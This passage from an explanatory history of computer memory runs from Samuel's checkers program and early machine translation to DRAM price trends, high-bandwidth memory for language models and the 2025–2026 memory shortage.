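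The program stored the saved positions on magnetic tape. To keep the collection small, it turned the board round where necessary so that the same side was always to move, and stored two positions that differed only in colour as one. It filed positions by features such as the number of pieces, which side was ahead and whether there were any kings, so that it could find a position without checking every one.

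The program also gave each position an age, which increased over time. Whenever it used a position, it halved the age, which Samuel called refreshing. When the age reached a set limit, the program deleted the position, which he called forgetting. Positions that kept coming up therefore stayed on the tape.

The tape eventually held about 53,000 positions at just under four words each, or about 200,000 words in total. This was six times the capacity of the largest core memory for a 704, but it filled less than a quarter of a reel of tape. The program learned to play very good openings and to recognise most won and lost endings many moves in advance. Its middle game did not improve much, and Samuel rated it a rather better-than-average novice.

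Openings and endings recur from game to game, but the middle game varies so much that Samuel's checkers program seldom met a position it had saved. Samuel estimated that it would need at least twenty times as many positions to play the middle game significantly better. A million positions of the same size would have fitted on about five reels of tape, but the program would have had to play for an impractically long time to collect them.

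Samuel introduced his second method as a way to save storage. The program would draw general lessons from its experience and keep only those, in its scoring formula. The formula multiplied features of a position, such as how freely each side could move, by weights and added the results. Samuel supplied 38 features, and the formula used 16 at a time.

During a game, the program compared the formula's score for the current position with the score it got by looking ahead. The look-ahead score was usually more reliable, so when the two differed, the program adjusted the weights to bring the formula's score closer to it. If a feature repeatedly proved of little use, the program replaced it with one from the reserve. The program practised against a second copy of itself whose weights stayed fixed during a game, and when the learning copy won, its weights were copied to the other.

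The program stored what it learned this way in sixteen weights and some running tallies. It soon played a good middle game and usually won quickly once it was a piece ahead, but its openings tended to be weak. Samuel reported that in eight to ten hours of machine time, a program could learn to play better than the person who wrote it. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, wrote that Samuel's program could occasionally beat checkers champions.

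The formula used far less memory than the saved scores on tape, and it produced a better middle game because it could score positions the program had never seen. A saved score helped only when the same position came up again. Positions do repeat in openings, so the tape worked better there.

### The PDP-10's address limit

Both price and address size limited the PDP-10's memory. Moravec puts the price of a new PDP-10 at about half a million dollars. The machine's addresses had 18 bits, so a program could refer directly to at most 2¹⁸, or 262,144, words of 36 bits each (about 9.4 million bits in total), however much memory a laboratory could afford. Its predecessor, the PDP-6, ran the same instructions and had the same limit.

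The PDP-6 at MIT's AI laboratory could address 262,144 words of memory. As far as Krakauer remembers, it had only 16,384 at first and 65,536 later, which severely limited the laboratory's research. In the fall of 1965 Fabri-Tek, a company in Minneapolis, received an order for the full amount. The core memory it delivered weighed 1,500 pounds, and the laboratory's staff called it "Moby", after the whale. According to the Computer History Museum's *FABRI-TEK Mass Core "Moby" Memory*, the memory was used on the PDP-6 from about 1967 and later on the PDP-10, until about 1986.

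Accounts of the price differ. Krakauer gives $380,000. Computer History Wiki's *Fabritek Core Memory* records the story of Gary Andersen, the Fabri-Tek engineer who helped negotiate the sale to Marvin Minsky. Andersen remembered agreeing on about $230,000 and believed that MIT eventually paid $240,000. Both accounts are recollections, and neither cites a contract or an invoice.

Andersen's figure of $240,000 fits better than Krakauer's $380,000 with what Andersen wrote at the time. In *Mass Core Storage*, Andersen (1967) says that Fabri-Tek had believed it could sell this kind of memory for two to three cents a bit. The MIT unit had 40-bit words, four bits longer than the computer needed, so it held 10,485,760 bits and would have cost between $210,000 and $315,000 at those prices. Andersen's figure comes to 2.3 cents a bit and Krakauer's to 3.6 cents. Even 3.6 cents is a small fraction of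 the 88 cents a bit that IBM charged for core on the 704.

The laboratory soon found uses for the space. Peter Samson wrote a Lisp program that filled the entire memory while it computed the fastest route over the whole New York subway, a ride of about 25 hours. Krakauer thinks Richard Greenblatt's chess program also used most of the memory, for a table of positions it had already evaluated. Samuel had kept a similar collection on tape, but Greenblatt's program could look up a position in core almost immediately.

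The PDP-10's 36-bit word suited Lisp because it exactly fit the two 18-bit addresses that make up a cell, but this left no spare bit for the garbage collector's mark. The laboratory considered using one of the Moby memory's four extra bits for the mark. According to Greenblatt, nothing came of this, partly because the older memory units the laboratory still used had no such bits. He and Tom Knight later designed a computer for Lisp in which every word had extra bits that helped with garbage collection and other tasks. Krakauer suspects that this idea came from the Moby memory.

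AI laboratories developed some memory techniques for reasons other than a shortage of memory. One was paging, which divides memory into fixed-size pieces that the computer can move between main memory and bulk storage as programs need them. In *Introduction to the COMTEX Microfiche Edition*, Minsky says that he and his colleagues had to invent paging and protection schemes for time-sharing, which lets several people use one computer at once. McCarthy had proposed time-sharing because he was frustrated at waiting hours or days for results.

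Engineers at Manchester had built paging into their Atlas computer by 1962 to make a small core memory and a large drum behave like a single large memory. Paging later became a standard feature of computers. On the PDP-10 it helped several programs share the machine, but each program still had only 18 bits for an address.

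## Why did language and general knowledge seem beyond any affordable memory?

A program that ran short of memory could often discard a result and work it out again later, as the Logic Theorist did. It couldn't do this with the meanings of words. King (1957), in *The Requirements of Lexical Storage*, pointed out that a computer can calculate the sine of an angle from a formula, but that it seems impossible to construct a word's meaning from its spelling, except for a few words that imitate sounds. A program that deals with language therefore has to store the meanings of its words and look them up. It also needs some of what people know about the things the words refer to, and in 1960 nobody could say how many bits that would take.

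### Two hundred and fifty words of Russian

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, an IBM 701 computer translated more than sixty Russian sentences into English. Leon Dostert of Georgetown University had arranged the project with IBM. His colleague Paul Garvin worked out the linguistic rules, and Peter Sheridan of IBM wrote the program. The operator, who knew no Russian, punched the sentences onto cards in Latin letters. The New York Times ran the story on its front page the next day. Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, writes that it was probably the most influential publicity machine translation has ever had.

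*Research in Language Translation on the IBM Type 701* (Sheridan, 1955) describes how Sheridan divided the translation program between two kinds of storage. The program had six rules for choosing between meanings and rearranging words, and a dictionary of 250 entries, with stems and endings counted separately. The instructions went into main memory, a bank of cathode-ray tubes that held 2,048 machine words of 36 bits, or about 74,000 bits. The dictionary went onto four magnetic drums, each of which also held 2,048 machine words. Reaching an entry on a drum took 40 milliseconds on average, more than three thousand times as long as reaching a word in the tubes, so Sheridan kept a small index in main memory that showed where each letter's entries began on the drums.

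One rule dealt with stems such as *ugl-*, which can mean "coal" or "angle". Its entry listed "coal" first and "angle" second, and carried the code 121. When the program reached this code, it checked the code of the next item and used the first translation if that was 221, or the second if it was 222. The ending *-a* carried 222, so the program printed "angle" for *ugla*, while for *uglya* it printed "coal". The linguists had settled the choice when they assigned the codes.

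The Globe and Mail (1954) reported that the 701 could "learn" about 500 words and that further work would need another machine. Sheridan's layout supports this figure. The entry for *opryedyelyayetsya* ("is determined") took up about fifteen drum words, including its codes and the blank words between its parts, so the drums had room for roughly 550 entries of that length. Dostert was more hopeful, and The Christian Science Monitor (1954) reported his view that the machine could potentially store hundreds of thousands of words. But even at ten drum words each, a hundred thousand entries would have filled the four drums more than 120 times. Tape could have held them, but it was too slow for looking up words one at a time.

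Dostert still expected rapid progress. In *701 Translator* (1954), IBM's press release for the demonstration, he forecast that electronic translation in important fields of several languages might be achieved in five years, or perhaps three. He also told reporters that a hundred rules would be enough for 20,000 words. The demonstration was weak evidence for this, because many of its sentences followed the same few patterns. Hutchins lists "Starch is produced out of potatoes", "Copper is obtained out of ore" and "Houses are constructed out of brick".

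### A dictionary on a glass disc

Gilbert King worked out how much memory a translating machine would need to keep up with foreign scientific and technical publishing. He put the output of the leading nations at about a billion words a year. Over the ten million seconds of a working year, that comes to a hundred words a second, which leaves a hundredth of a second to find each word.

An ordinary dictionary has some 60,000 words, but King wanted a separate entry for every inflected form because the endings give clues to the grammar, and that raised the number to about a million. An entry took about 250 bits at the time, and he expected more sophisticated programs to need about 1,000. At 1,000 bits each, a million entries would take 10⁹ bits, the figure Turing had allowed for the imitation game. IBM's *Final Report on Computer Set AN/GSQ-16 (XW-1)* (1959), which describes work that King directed,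 supports the total with a second estimate. It says that the designers had "to box a linguist in the machine" and, without giving a basis for the number, that an expert's brain holds 10⁹ bits of professional knowledge.

No memory on the market was both large enough and fast enough. Core and drums were fast enough or nearly so, but far too small, and tape was much too slow. King's group built a new kind of memory, the photoscopic disc, for the US Air Force. It held about as much as a reel of tape and could find an entry thousands of times faster.

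| Memory | Capacity in bits | Time to reach an entry |
|---|---|---|
| King's requirement | 1,000 million | 0.01 seconds |
| Largest core memory for an IBM 704 | 1.2 million | 0.000012 seconds |
| IBM 704 drum | 0.3 million | 0.012 seconds |
| One reel of IBM 704 tape | 32 million | up to six minutes |
| Photoscopic disc | 30 million | 0.035 seconds on average |

The disc was a ten-inch plate of glass with 700 circular tracks in a ring about a third of an inch wide. Each bit was a pair of photographed squares, one black and one clear, and their order distinguished a 1 from a 0. A cathode-ray tube shone a spot of light through the spinning disc onto a detector. To find a Russian word, the machine read a little of one track, compared it with the word, and moved the light forwards or backwards, much as a person flips through a dictionary. When it had just passed the right place, it read every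 entry on that track. It tried longer entries first, so that it would find "time constant" before "time". If the word wasn't there, the machine spelled it out in Latin letters and printed it in red.

The extra capacity made the program simpler. Sheridan had split words into stems and endings and looked up each part. On the disc, every form of a word had its own entry, so the machine no longer had to take words apart, though the dictionary became more than ten times as long. Shiner (1958), in *The USAF Automatic Language Translator, Mark I*, estimated that translating a word would cost a twentieth of a cent with the disc and a quarter of a cent with magnetic tape.

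The machine couldn't write to the disc, so the group had to photograph a new disc to change the dictionary, which it could do about once a day. The disc also held only about 3% of the 10⁹ bits that King wanted. His engineers saw no obstacle in principle to reaching that capacity, since they had already photographed marks a third as wide, which would fit about ten times as many bits into the same area. By the mid-1960s a successor held a Russian dictionary of 150,000 words in 65 million bits.

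### What cheaper machines could fix

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel surveyed machine translation in 1951, the year he became the first person to hold a research post in the field, at MIT. He reported that German had between one and two million word forms, too many to search quickly enough in any affordable memory. Researchers at the University of California in Los Angeles hoped to manage with about 10,000 well-chosen words, which would cover more than 90 per cent of an average text and leave an editor to guess the rest.

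Bar-Hillel (1951), in *The Present State of Research on Mechanical Translation*, rejected this plan. He argued that the missing words would be the rare ones, which are the hardest to guess and often carry the most information, so the machine would need the whole vocabulary. But he saw no reason to doubt that engineers would solve the storage problem, and he listed magnetic, electronic and photoelectric devices as candidates.

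Nine years later, Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, still expected large, cheap and fast memories within a few years. The field then employed the equivalent of 200 to 250 people full time and had spent about $3 million in 1958. He objected to the cost of translating on the machines then in use. A program at Harvard could replace Russian words with English ones at about 25 words a minute on a UNIVAC II, four to six times as fast as an expert could translate. But an hour on the computer cost a hundred times as much as an hour of the translator's time, so each word cost roughly twenty times as much. A person still had to turn the output into readable English.

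The Harvard group estimated that a faster computer with King's disc would have brought the cost of the raw output down to slightly more than that of a good human translation. Bar-Hillel thought that a computer twice as cost-effective as the IBM 709, combined with the disc and two or three years of concentrated work, would make it economical to pair a machine with a human editor, though he admitted that this belief was "somewhat irrational". Better hardware could remove the objection about cost, but the translations would still need a human editor.

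### The box was in the pen

Bar-Hillel (1960) presented his objection in principle in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, an appendix to the same survey. His example was a short story about a boy called Little John, who looks for his toy box and is delighted to find it. The story gives the box's location in the sentence "The box was in the pen."

A pen can be a writing tool or an enclosure where small children play. Every reader of the story chooses the enclosure, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. The Georgetown program's rules could not help, because the grammar is the same for both meanings.

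Many researchers expected the surrounding words to settle such cases. Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation had argued in a 1949 memorandum that a word becomes unambiguous if the reader sees enough of the text on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true only of intelligent readers. A machine with enough memory for an entire book would still lack the reader's knowledge that toy boxes are bigger than writing pens and smaller than playpens. Nearby words could also mislead a program. One that learned that "pen" near "inkstand" means the writing tool would get "The pen was in the inkstand" right but "The inkstand was in the pen" wrong.

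When he put this to colleagues, they usually suggested giving the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that this would require a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and called the idea "utterly chimerical". His reason was that the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite, which had little to do with the price of memory. Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when needed instead of storing them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine draw the same inferences in the same circumstances.

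The chair example is better evidence of a programming problem than of a storage problem. If people infer most of what they know, a machine would have to store only the facts it starts from. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might conceivably make such inferences, so his argument showed only that nobody in 1960 knew how to write the program. He also conceded that sentences of this kind might be rare in some scientific texts, and that whole articles might have none. They still mattered because a translation service could not know in advance which articles had none, so it would always need an editor if it promised the quality of a human translator.

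Bar-Hillel had a stronger case when he warned that early success would make the remaining work look easy. Suppose a Russian sentence of twenty words has tens of thousands of possible English versions, and a program reduces them to about eighty by settling the translation of all but four words. Although the work may look almost finished, the remaining choices are the ones the program's methods could not settle. He expected them to take many times as much work as had already been done.

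### The price of an encyclopedia

In March 1960 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider considered what it would cost to put recorded knowledge into a computer. He wanted people and computers to work on problems together. He tracked his own working hours and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting ready to think, and much more of it finding information than digesting it. A computer that held the scientific literature could save much of this time.

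In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) wrote that storing any appreciable part of a technical literature would take "billions of bits and, unless things change markedly, billions of dollars". That is about a dollar a bit, close to IBM's list price for core memory. He concluded that scientific papers would stay on paper. The computer might store their numerical data and references, and would help people find, deliver and return books.

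Turing put the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. Core memory to hold it would have cost $400 million at 20 cents a bit, the price commonly given for 1960, and $1.76 billion at the 88 cents a bit that IBM charged for the 704.

Slower storage was much cheaper. The encyclopedia's text would have fitted on 62 reels of tape or 67 of King's discs. Even with a separate IBM tape drive for every reel, at $29,800 each, the drives would have cost about $1.8 million. The encyclopedia has about 56 million words, assuming six bits a character and six characters a word. Bar-Hillel estimated that keypunching cost up to half a cent a word, which would have added up to $280,000. A government could have afforded a machine-readable encyclopedia in 1960 if users were willing to wait minutes for an article.

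A printed encyclopedia stored in a computer would not have been the encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had in mind. Printed encyclopedias don't mention that a toy box doesn't fit inside a fountain pen, because their readers already know it. A program of 1960 could also have found an article by its title but could not have used the contents to interpret a sentence.

Licklider expected memory that a computer could read but not erase to ease the problem somewhat. He thought it would be more compact and much less expensive than core or tape, and he imagined publishers supplying it with the contents already recorded. King's disc was an early example of this kind of memory. Licklider also expected that in ten or fifteen years many users would share the cost of "gigantic memories" at central libraries, which they would reach over leased lines.

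He thought the organisation of a large memory mattered as well as its price, and described a scheme by Edward Fredkin called trie memory. To look up a name, the program goes to a starting block and finds the cell for the first letter. That cell contains the address of another block, where the program finds the cell for the second letter, and so on to the end of the name. Names share blocks until their letters differ, so "Egan, J. P." and "Egan, James" would separate only after the J. The scheme wastes space in a small memory, where few names share their beginnings, but becomes more efficient as the memory grows. The time to find a name depends on its length, not on how many other names the memory holds.

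### Meanings entered by hand

Ross Quillian, a doctoral student at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, tried to store some of the knowledge behind words in a program he called a semantic memory. He presented it in his 1966 thesis and a 1968 book chapter. Each word had one main entry in a network, which linked to its definitions. "Plant" had three, for the living thing, the industrial works and the act of putting a seed in the ground. Every word used in a definition linked back to its own main entry. The program could therefore go from "plant" to "food" and on to whatever the network held about food, without storing any of it twice.

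To compare two words, the program followed the links outwards from both, one step at a time, and marked each entry with the word it had started from. When it reached an entry already marked with the other word, it traced the two paths back and expressed the connection in English. For "cry" and "comfort" the paths met at "sad". The program reported that to cry is, among other things, to make a sad sound, and that to comfort can be to make something less sad.

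Quillian's program probably had definitions for only twenty words in memory at one time. Histories of AI often say that its whole vocabulary was twenty words because no more would fit, but that can't be literally true, since the definitions used many other words. The three for "plant" include leaves, food, air, water, earth, seeds and industry. The vocabulary was tiny either way, and memory was only part of the difficulty. A larger computer would have held more definitions, but a person would still have had to encode each one by hand.

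### Learning from text

Bar-Hillel had named an alternative to writing everything down. In 1951 he wrote that removing ambiguity would take either the frequencies of word sequences or a "learning" organ. He thought the frequencies were out of reach, because there were probably billions of possible pairs of German words alone, and that work on learning had hardly begun. By 1960 he was warning colleagues not to expect much from statistics, but he was still interested in learning. He did not believe that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever translate consistently well.

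The language models of 2025 and 2026 do learn, and they start from the statistics of text. Developers train a model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of writing by adjusting billions of numbers inside it. People write about toys, boxes and playpens in ways that reflect their sizes, so a model that predicts such writing well learns something about those sizes without anyone entering them as facts. Given the story about Little John, current models interpret "pen" as a playpen. They also draw many everyday inferences, including the ones about the chairs, though nobody supplied the scheme of inference that Bar-Hillel found missing.

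He preferred a visibly rough translation to a smooth one that was 95 per cent correct, because readers of smooth text have few clues to where the errors are. This practical warning still applies to language models, which produce fluent text whether or not it is right.

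## How did memory become cheap, and has it stayed cheap?

Large language models keep billions of numbers in fast memory, which nobody could have afforded at 1960 prices. Between 1960 and early 2025 the price of a bit fell about a billionfold, mainly because manufacturers stopped making each bit separately and began printing them in bulk. The price then rose, and in September 2026 buyers paid roughly five times as much for memory as a year earlier. That was still tens of millions of times less per bit than magnetic-core memory had cost.

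### From threading to printing

Even after machines took over the threading, a core memory twice as large needed twice as many rings. By the mid-1970s, factories were making 20 to 30 billion rings a year, according to the University of Amsterdam page. Half a megabyte of core bought in 1967 cost £330,000 and weighed 2,720 kilograms, according to Newcastle University's *512MByte of Memory* (2004). The price was about 22 US cents a bit at the exchange rate for most of that year.

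In 1966 Robert Dennard of IBM invented a memory cell made of one transistor and one capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. A charged capacitor represents 1 and an empty one represents 0. The transistor is a switch between the capacitor and the bit line, a wire that all the cells in a column share. A second wire, the word line, turns on all the transistors in a row.

To write, the chip turns on a row and puts a high or low voltage on each bit line, which fills or drains the capacitors. To read, it turns on the row and lets the capacitors discharge onto their bit lines. An amplifier on each line detects the tiny change in voltage and enlarges it. Reading a cell disturbs what it holds, as with core memory, so the amplifier also puts the original charge back.

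The charge also leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every row many times a second. This is why engineers call the device dynamic random-access memory, or DRAM. The Manchester cathode-ray tubes of 1948 had needed the same constant rewriting. Rewriting takes extra circuitry. The Computer History Museum's *1970* explains that the simpler cell made the chip smaller, and that this saving outweighed the complication.

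A factory makes DRAM by printing it on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It coats the wafer with a light-sensitive layer, shines light through a patterned mask, and etches or treats the silicon where the light fell. It repeats this with more masks, typically 10 to 30 in all, until the transistors, capacitors and wires are complete. Each step works on a great many cells at once, so the cost of a wafer depends much more on the number of steps than on the number of cells.

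Flamm (2018), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, reduces the economics to one equation. Applied to memory, it is:

cost per bit = cost of processing a square millimetre of silicon × square millimetres per bit

Until the mid-1990s, the industry introduced a new generation of printing equipment about every three years, and each generation made the smallest printable feature 30 per cent narrower. A memory cell that shrinks by 30 per cent in both directions takes up about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Finer printing made each wafer more expensive to process, but manufacturers periodically moved to larger wafers, which kept the cost per square millimetre nearly constant over the long run. Finer printing alone therefore halved the cost of a bit about every three years, a fall of 21 per cent a year.

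DRAM prices fell faster than that before 1985, partly because designers also fit each cell into less space. The earliest DRAMs used four to six transistors per bit, and later ones used three and then just one, as in Dennard's design.

Printing chips is cheap per bit only at an enormous scale. Bell and Gray estimated in *The Revolution Yet to Happen* (1997) that the price of a chip factory doubled with each three-year generation. The cost of a transistor kept falling because the factories made so many of them.

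### When chips overtook core

The first commercial memory chips, in 1965, held 8 or 16 bits. Intel's 1103, which went on sale in 1970, was the first to compete seriously with magnetic-core memory. It held 1,024 bits and cost a cent a bit, or about $10 a chip. Intel used a three-transistor cell that Bill Regitz of Honeywell had devised and offered to chip manufacturers, rather than Dennard's one-transistor cell. Intel's first attempt, the 1102, had so many problems that it never reached the market, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *1-Kbit DRAM (Intel, U.S.A.)*. Mostek adopted the one-transistor cell in 1976 for a chip with 16,384 bits.

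Accounts differ on when chips became cheaper than core. The Computer History Museum's *1970* says the 1103 chip began quickly replacing core in 1970, the year IBM announced its first computer with a main memory made entirely of chips. The University of Amsterdam page puts the turning point in 1974, when both kinds of memory cost one cent per bit, and adds that 95 per cent of main memories were still core in 1976.

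The two prices probably cover different things. A cent a bit in 1970 bought a bare chip, while a working memory also needed circuit boards, a power supply and refreshing circuits. The 95 per cent figure comes from a textbook published in 1976, so it may describe an earlier year or count old machines still in use. The trade magazine Electronics (1973) credited the 1103 with showing that DRAM could compete with core in mainframes. That fits a changeover from core to DRAM that began in 1970 and took most of the decade.

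### Moore's observation

In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then director of research at the chip manufacturer Fairchild and later a founder of Intel, wrote a short magazine article about how many components would fit on a chip. He was interested in the number that made each component cheapest. Putting more components on a chip spreads its cost over more of them, but a larger chip is more likely to contain a flaw that ruins it, so beyond some size the cost per component rises again. The National Academies' *Productivity and Cyclicality in Semiconductors* (2004) describes the graph in Moore's article as a projection of the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each one.

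The number of components had been growing by "roughly a factor of two per year", as Moore put it in a passage quoted in Wikipedia's *Moore's law*. He expected this to continue for ten years, reaching about 65,000 components by 1975. Ten doublings multiply a number by 1,024, so the starting number was about 64. He did not think this growth would require finer printing, since 65,000 components of the size already in production would fit on a quarter of a square inch.

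The number of components on memory chips grew a little more slowly. Mostek's 1976 chip had two components for each of its 16,384 bits, or about 33,000, not counting the surrounding circuits. In 1975 Moore changed his forecast to a doubling every two years. DRAM capacity grew faster than that for two decades. Bell and Gray list 1,024 bits per chip in 1972 and 64 million in 1996, which is sixteen doublings in 24 years, or one every eighteen months.

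Moore's observation was about the number of components on a chip, but it became a rule about prices because the cost of processing silicon stayed nearly constant as that number grew.

### Prices from 1957 to 2026

The longest record of memory prices is a list compiled by the retired computer scientist John McCallum, with prices going back to 1957. Stanford's *Memory Prices* continues it from mid-2024 with the price of the cheapest new memory on Amazon each month. Stanford's basic series is not adjusted for inflation, while Our World in Data's *Historical price of memory* (2024) converts McCallum's prices to 2020 dollars.

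The table below gives prices in dollars, not adjusted for inflation. Other prices fill gaps in the record. A gigabyte here is 2³⁰ bytes, or about 8.6 billion bits.

| Date | Price per gigabyte | What the price is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | $420 billion | transistor flip-flops at $49 a bit |
| 1960 | $1.7 billion to $7.6 billion | core at 20 to 88 cents a bit |
| 1970 | $86 million | Intel 1103 chips at 1 cent a bit |
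| 1979 | about $10 million | cheapest memory on sale |
| 1990 | about $31,000 | chips, estimated from a price index |
| end of 1999 | about $630 | chips, estimated from a price index |
| 2009 | about $10 | cheapest memory on sale |
| September 2020 | $3.56 | 16-gigabyte kit |
| February 2025 | $1.41 | 64-gigabyte kit, older DDR4 type |
| September 2026 | $20 to $22 | 64-gigabyte kit, current DDR5 type |

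McCallum's first entry, for 1957, makes the fall in price look larger than it was. It is the price of a single flip-flop, scaled up to a size of memory that nobody would have built from flip-flops. Core memory was already on sale, and IBM's list price for it was about a fifty-sixth of the flip-flop's price. Between the 1957 and 1960 entries, the price appears to halve every six months or faster, but only because the entries are for different kinds of memory.

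The figures for 1979 and 2009 are round numbers that a reader took from Stanford's chart in *Historical memory prices 1960-2026*, an online discussion started by vga1. The figures for 1990 and 1999 were calculated by starting from a cent a bit in 1974 and applying Flamm's yearly price changes for DRAM. The same calculation gives $104 for early 2005 and $4.70 for the end of 2016. Battle Penguin's *When was the last time RAM was this expensive?* (2026), a buyer's collection of old receipts, shows $76 for 2005 and $5.50 to $5.94 for 2016. It is also the source of the 2020 and 2025 prices.

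The match is worse in the 1980s. *Processor Technology Advert* gives a price of £80,800 (about $130,000) a gigabyte for April 1987, nearly twice what the index implies. The estimate for 1990 could be too low by a similar factor.

Inflation has a fairly small effect on this comparison. A dollar in 1960 bought about as much as ten dollars do now, so adjusting for inflation would make the 1960 price ten times higher. That would add between three and four halvings to the roughly thirty it took to get from core memory at 20 cents to the price in early 2025.

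### How long the price took to halve

If the price falls from p₁ in year t₁ to p₂ in year t₂, the number of times it has halved is ln(p₁/p₂) / ln 2. Dividing the time by the number of halvings gives the halving time T:

T = (t₂ − t₁) ln 2 / ln(p₁/p₂)

The price of memory fell from about $10 million a gigabyte in 1979 to about $10 in 2009, a factor of a million. On average, it halved every 1.5 years (30 × 0.693 / 13.8, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2 and 13.8 is that of a million).

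From the flip-flop of 1957 to February 2025, the price of memory halved every 1.8 years on average. Starting instead from core memory in 1960, the halving time is 2.0 years at IBM's price and 2.2 years at 20 cents a bit. Extending the 20-cent calculation to September 2026 raises it to 2.5 years. AI Impacts' *Trends in DRAM price per gigabyte* fitted a trend to McCallum's prices up to 2018, in 2020 dollars, and found that they fell by 36 per cent a year, halving about every year and a half.

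These averages combine very different periods. When the source gives a yearly fall r instead of two prices, the formula is T = ln 2 / −ln(1 − r). The first row uses the University of Amsterdam's figure for core memory, and the others use Flamm's figures for DRAM.

| Period | Change per year | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1974 (core) | −19% | 3.3 years |
| 1974–1980 | −46% | 1.1 years |
| 1980–1985 | −43% | 1.2 years |
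| 1985–1990 | −25% | 2.4 years |
| 1990–1995 | −17% | 3.6 years |
| 1995–1999 | −46% | 1.1 years |
| 1999–2005 | −29% | 2.0 years |
| 2005–2011 | −38% | 1.5 years |
| 2011–2016 | +2% | none |

The price of memory has fallen slowly during two periods, for different reasons. In one of them, from 1985 to 1995, US and European trade disputes with Asian chipmakers kept prices up, according to Flamm. Chip printing continued to improve, and in the mid-1990s the industry began introducing new equipment every two years instead of three. The price then fell as fast as it had in the 1970s.

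The slowdown after 2011 has lasted longer and has more to do with the technology. A DRAM capacitor must hold enough charge for the amplifier to detect, which limits how far it can shrink. Manufacturers had been building capacitors in three dimensions since the late 1990s to save area. By the mid-2010s, Micron, one of the three large DRAM manufacturers, regularly told investors that "scaling limits" were slowing growth. AI Impacts found that the prices McCallum collected had fallen by only 15 per cent a year since 2010, a rate that halves the price every 4.3 years.

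Competition had also weakened. By 2011, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron made 80 to 90 per cent of the world's DRAM, which left buyers with few alternatives in a shortage. Flamm's evidence doesn't show how much of the slowdown this weaker competition explains. During a smaller shortage, the price of the same kind of kit in Battle Penguin's receipts rose from $5.94 a gigabyte in December 2016 to $10.31 two years later.

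### Why large models need fast memory

A language model's parameters are the numbers that developers adjust in training. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), the processor fetches the parameters it needs from memory and calculates with them. In the simplest design it needs all of them for every token, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would have to move a terabyte (a trillion bytes) per token.

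The model also needs working storage for each conversation. For every token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, called keys and values, which it uses again for all later tokens. Storing these lists avoids recomputing them, the same exchange of memory for time that the Logic Theorist made in 1956. If a model has 80 layers and each list contains 1,024 two-byte numbers, a token takes up 2 × 1,024 × 2 × 80 = 327,680 bytes, and a conversation of 100,000 tokens takes up about 33 gigabytes. Many users can share one copy of the parameters, but each conversation needs its own keys and values.

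Ordinary DRAM can hold this much data but can't deliver it quickly enough. A common DDR5 module sends 64 bits at a time, 6 billion times a second, or 48 gigabytes a second. Reading all of a 32-gigabyte module at that rate takes two-thirds of a second, so a model that had to do this for every token would produce fewer than two tokens a second.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of cell but has many more connections. The manufacturer stacks eight or more thin DRAM chips, joins them with vertical wires through the silicon, and mounts the stack right beside the processor. The newest generation, HBM4, has 2,048 data connections per stack and can deliver about two terabytes a second. At that speed, reading a 36-gigabyte stack takes 18 milliseconds. A trillion-parameter model would fill 28 such stacks. Because the processors read all the stacks at once, the model could produce up to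 55 tokens a second for one user.

HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM, because one bad chip or connection can spoil a whole stack. Its price per gigabyte rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while the price of ordinary DRAM was still falling. HBM also takes up more factory capacity. Micron told investors in 2024 that a gigabyte of HBM took about three times as much wafer to make as a gigabyte of DDR5.

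### The shortage of 2025 and 2026

When manufacturers switched factories to making memory for AI, they had less capacity for everything else. At the end of 2025, Micron decided to give up Crucial, its consumer brand. Battle Penguin bought a 32-gigabyte DDR5 kit for $86 in September 2025 and found it priced at $370 in March 2026.

Prices continued to rise through the summer. Burke, Williams and Thang (2026), in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market*, compared retail listings a year apart and found that 32-gigabyte DDR5 kits had risen 363 per cent on average by September 2026. Fast 64-gigabyte kits had gone from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400, or $20 to $22 a gigabyte. Battle Penguin had last paid that much in 2009, before adjusting for inflation. Stanford's series shows a smaller rise, with a price of only $5.38 a gigabyte in February 2026, but it tracks the cheapest listing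 of any type, and readers of the chart noticed that its latest entries were for DDR3, which is two generations old.

Large customers buy on contract, and their prices also rose steeply. Eastmoney's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), a Chinese report of figures from the market research firm TrendForce, gives increases of about 80 per cent in the second quarter of 2026 and 40 per cent in the third. Together, these increases bring the price to about 2.5 times its level six months earlier.

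According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the research firm Counterpoint found that worldwide DRAM revenue in the third quarter was nearly $200 billion, 369 per cent higher than a year before, while shipments had grown by only about 4 per cent. Revenue per unit shipped was therefore 4.5 times as high. Part of that increase may reflect a shift towards expensive HBM, but the retail price of ordinary memory kits rose by almost the same factor.

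*Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) attributes the shortage to AI demand for HBM. By the autumn, demand for ordinary server memory was adding to the shortage. *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲* (蘇, 2026) reports TrendForce's finding that cloud companies were ordering more of this memory to run AI agents, and that manufacturers could not fill the orders because components and packaging were limited. Phone and PC makers were competing for output from the same factories, and TrendForce expected the supply for PCs to shrink further in 2027.

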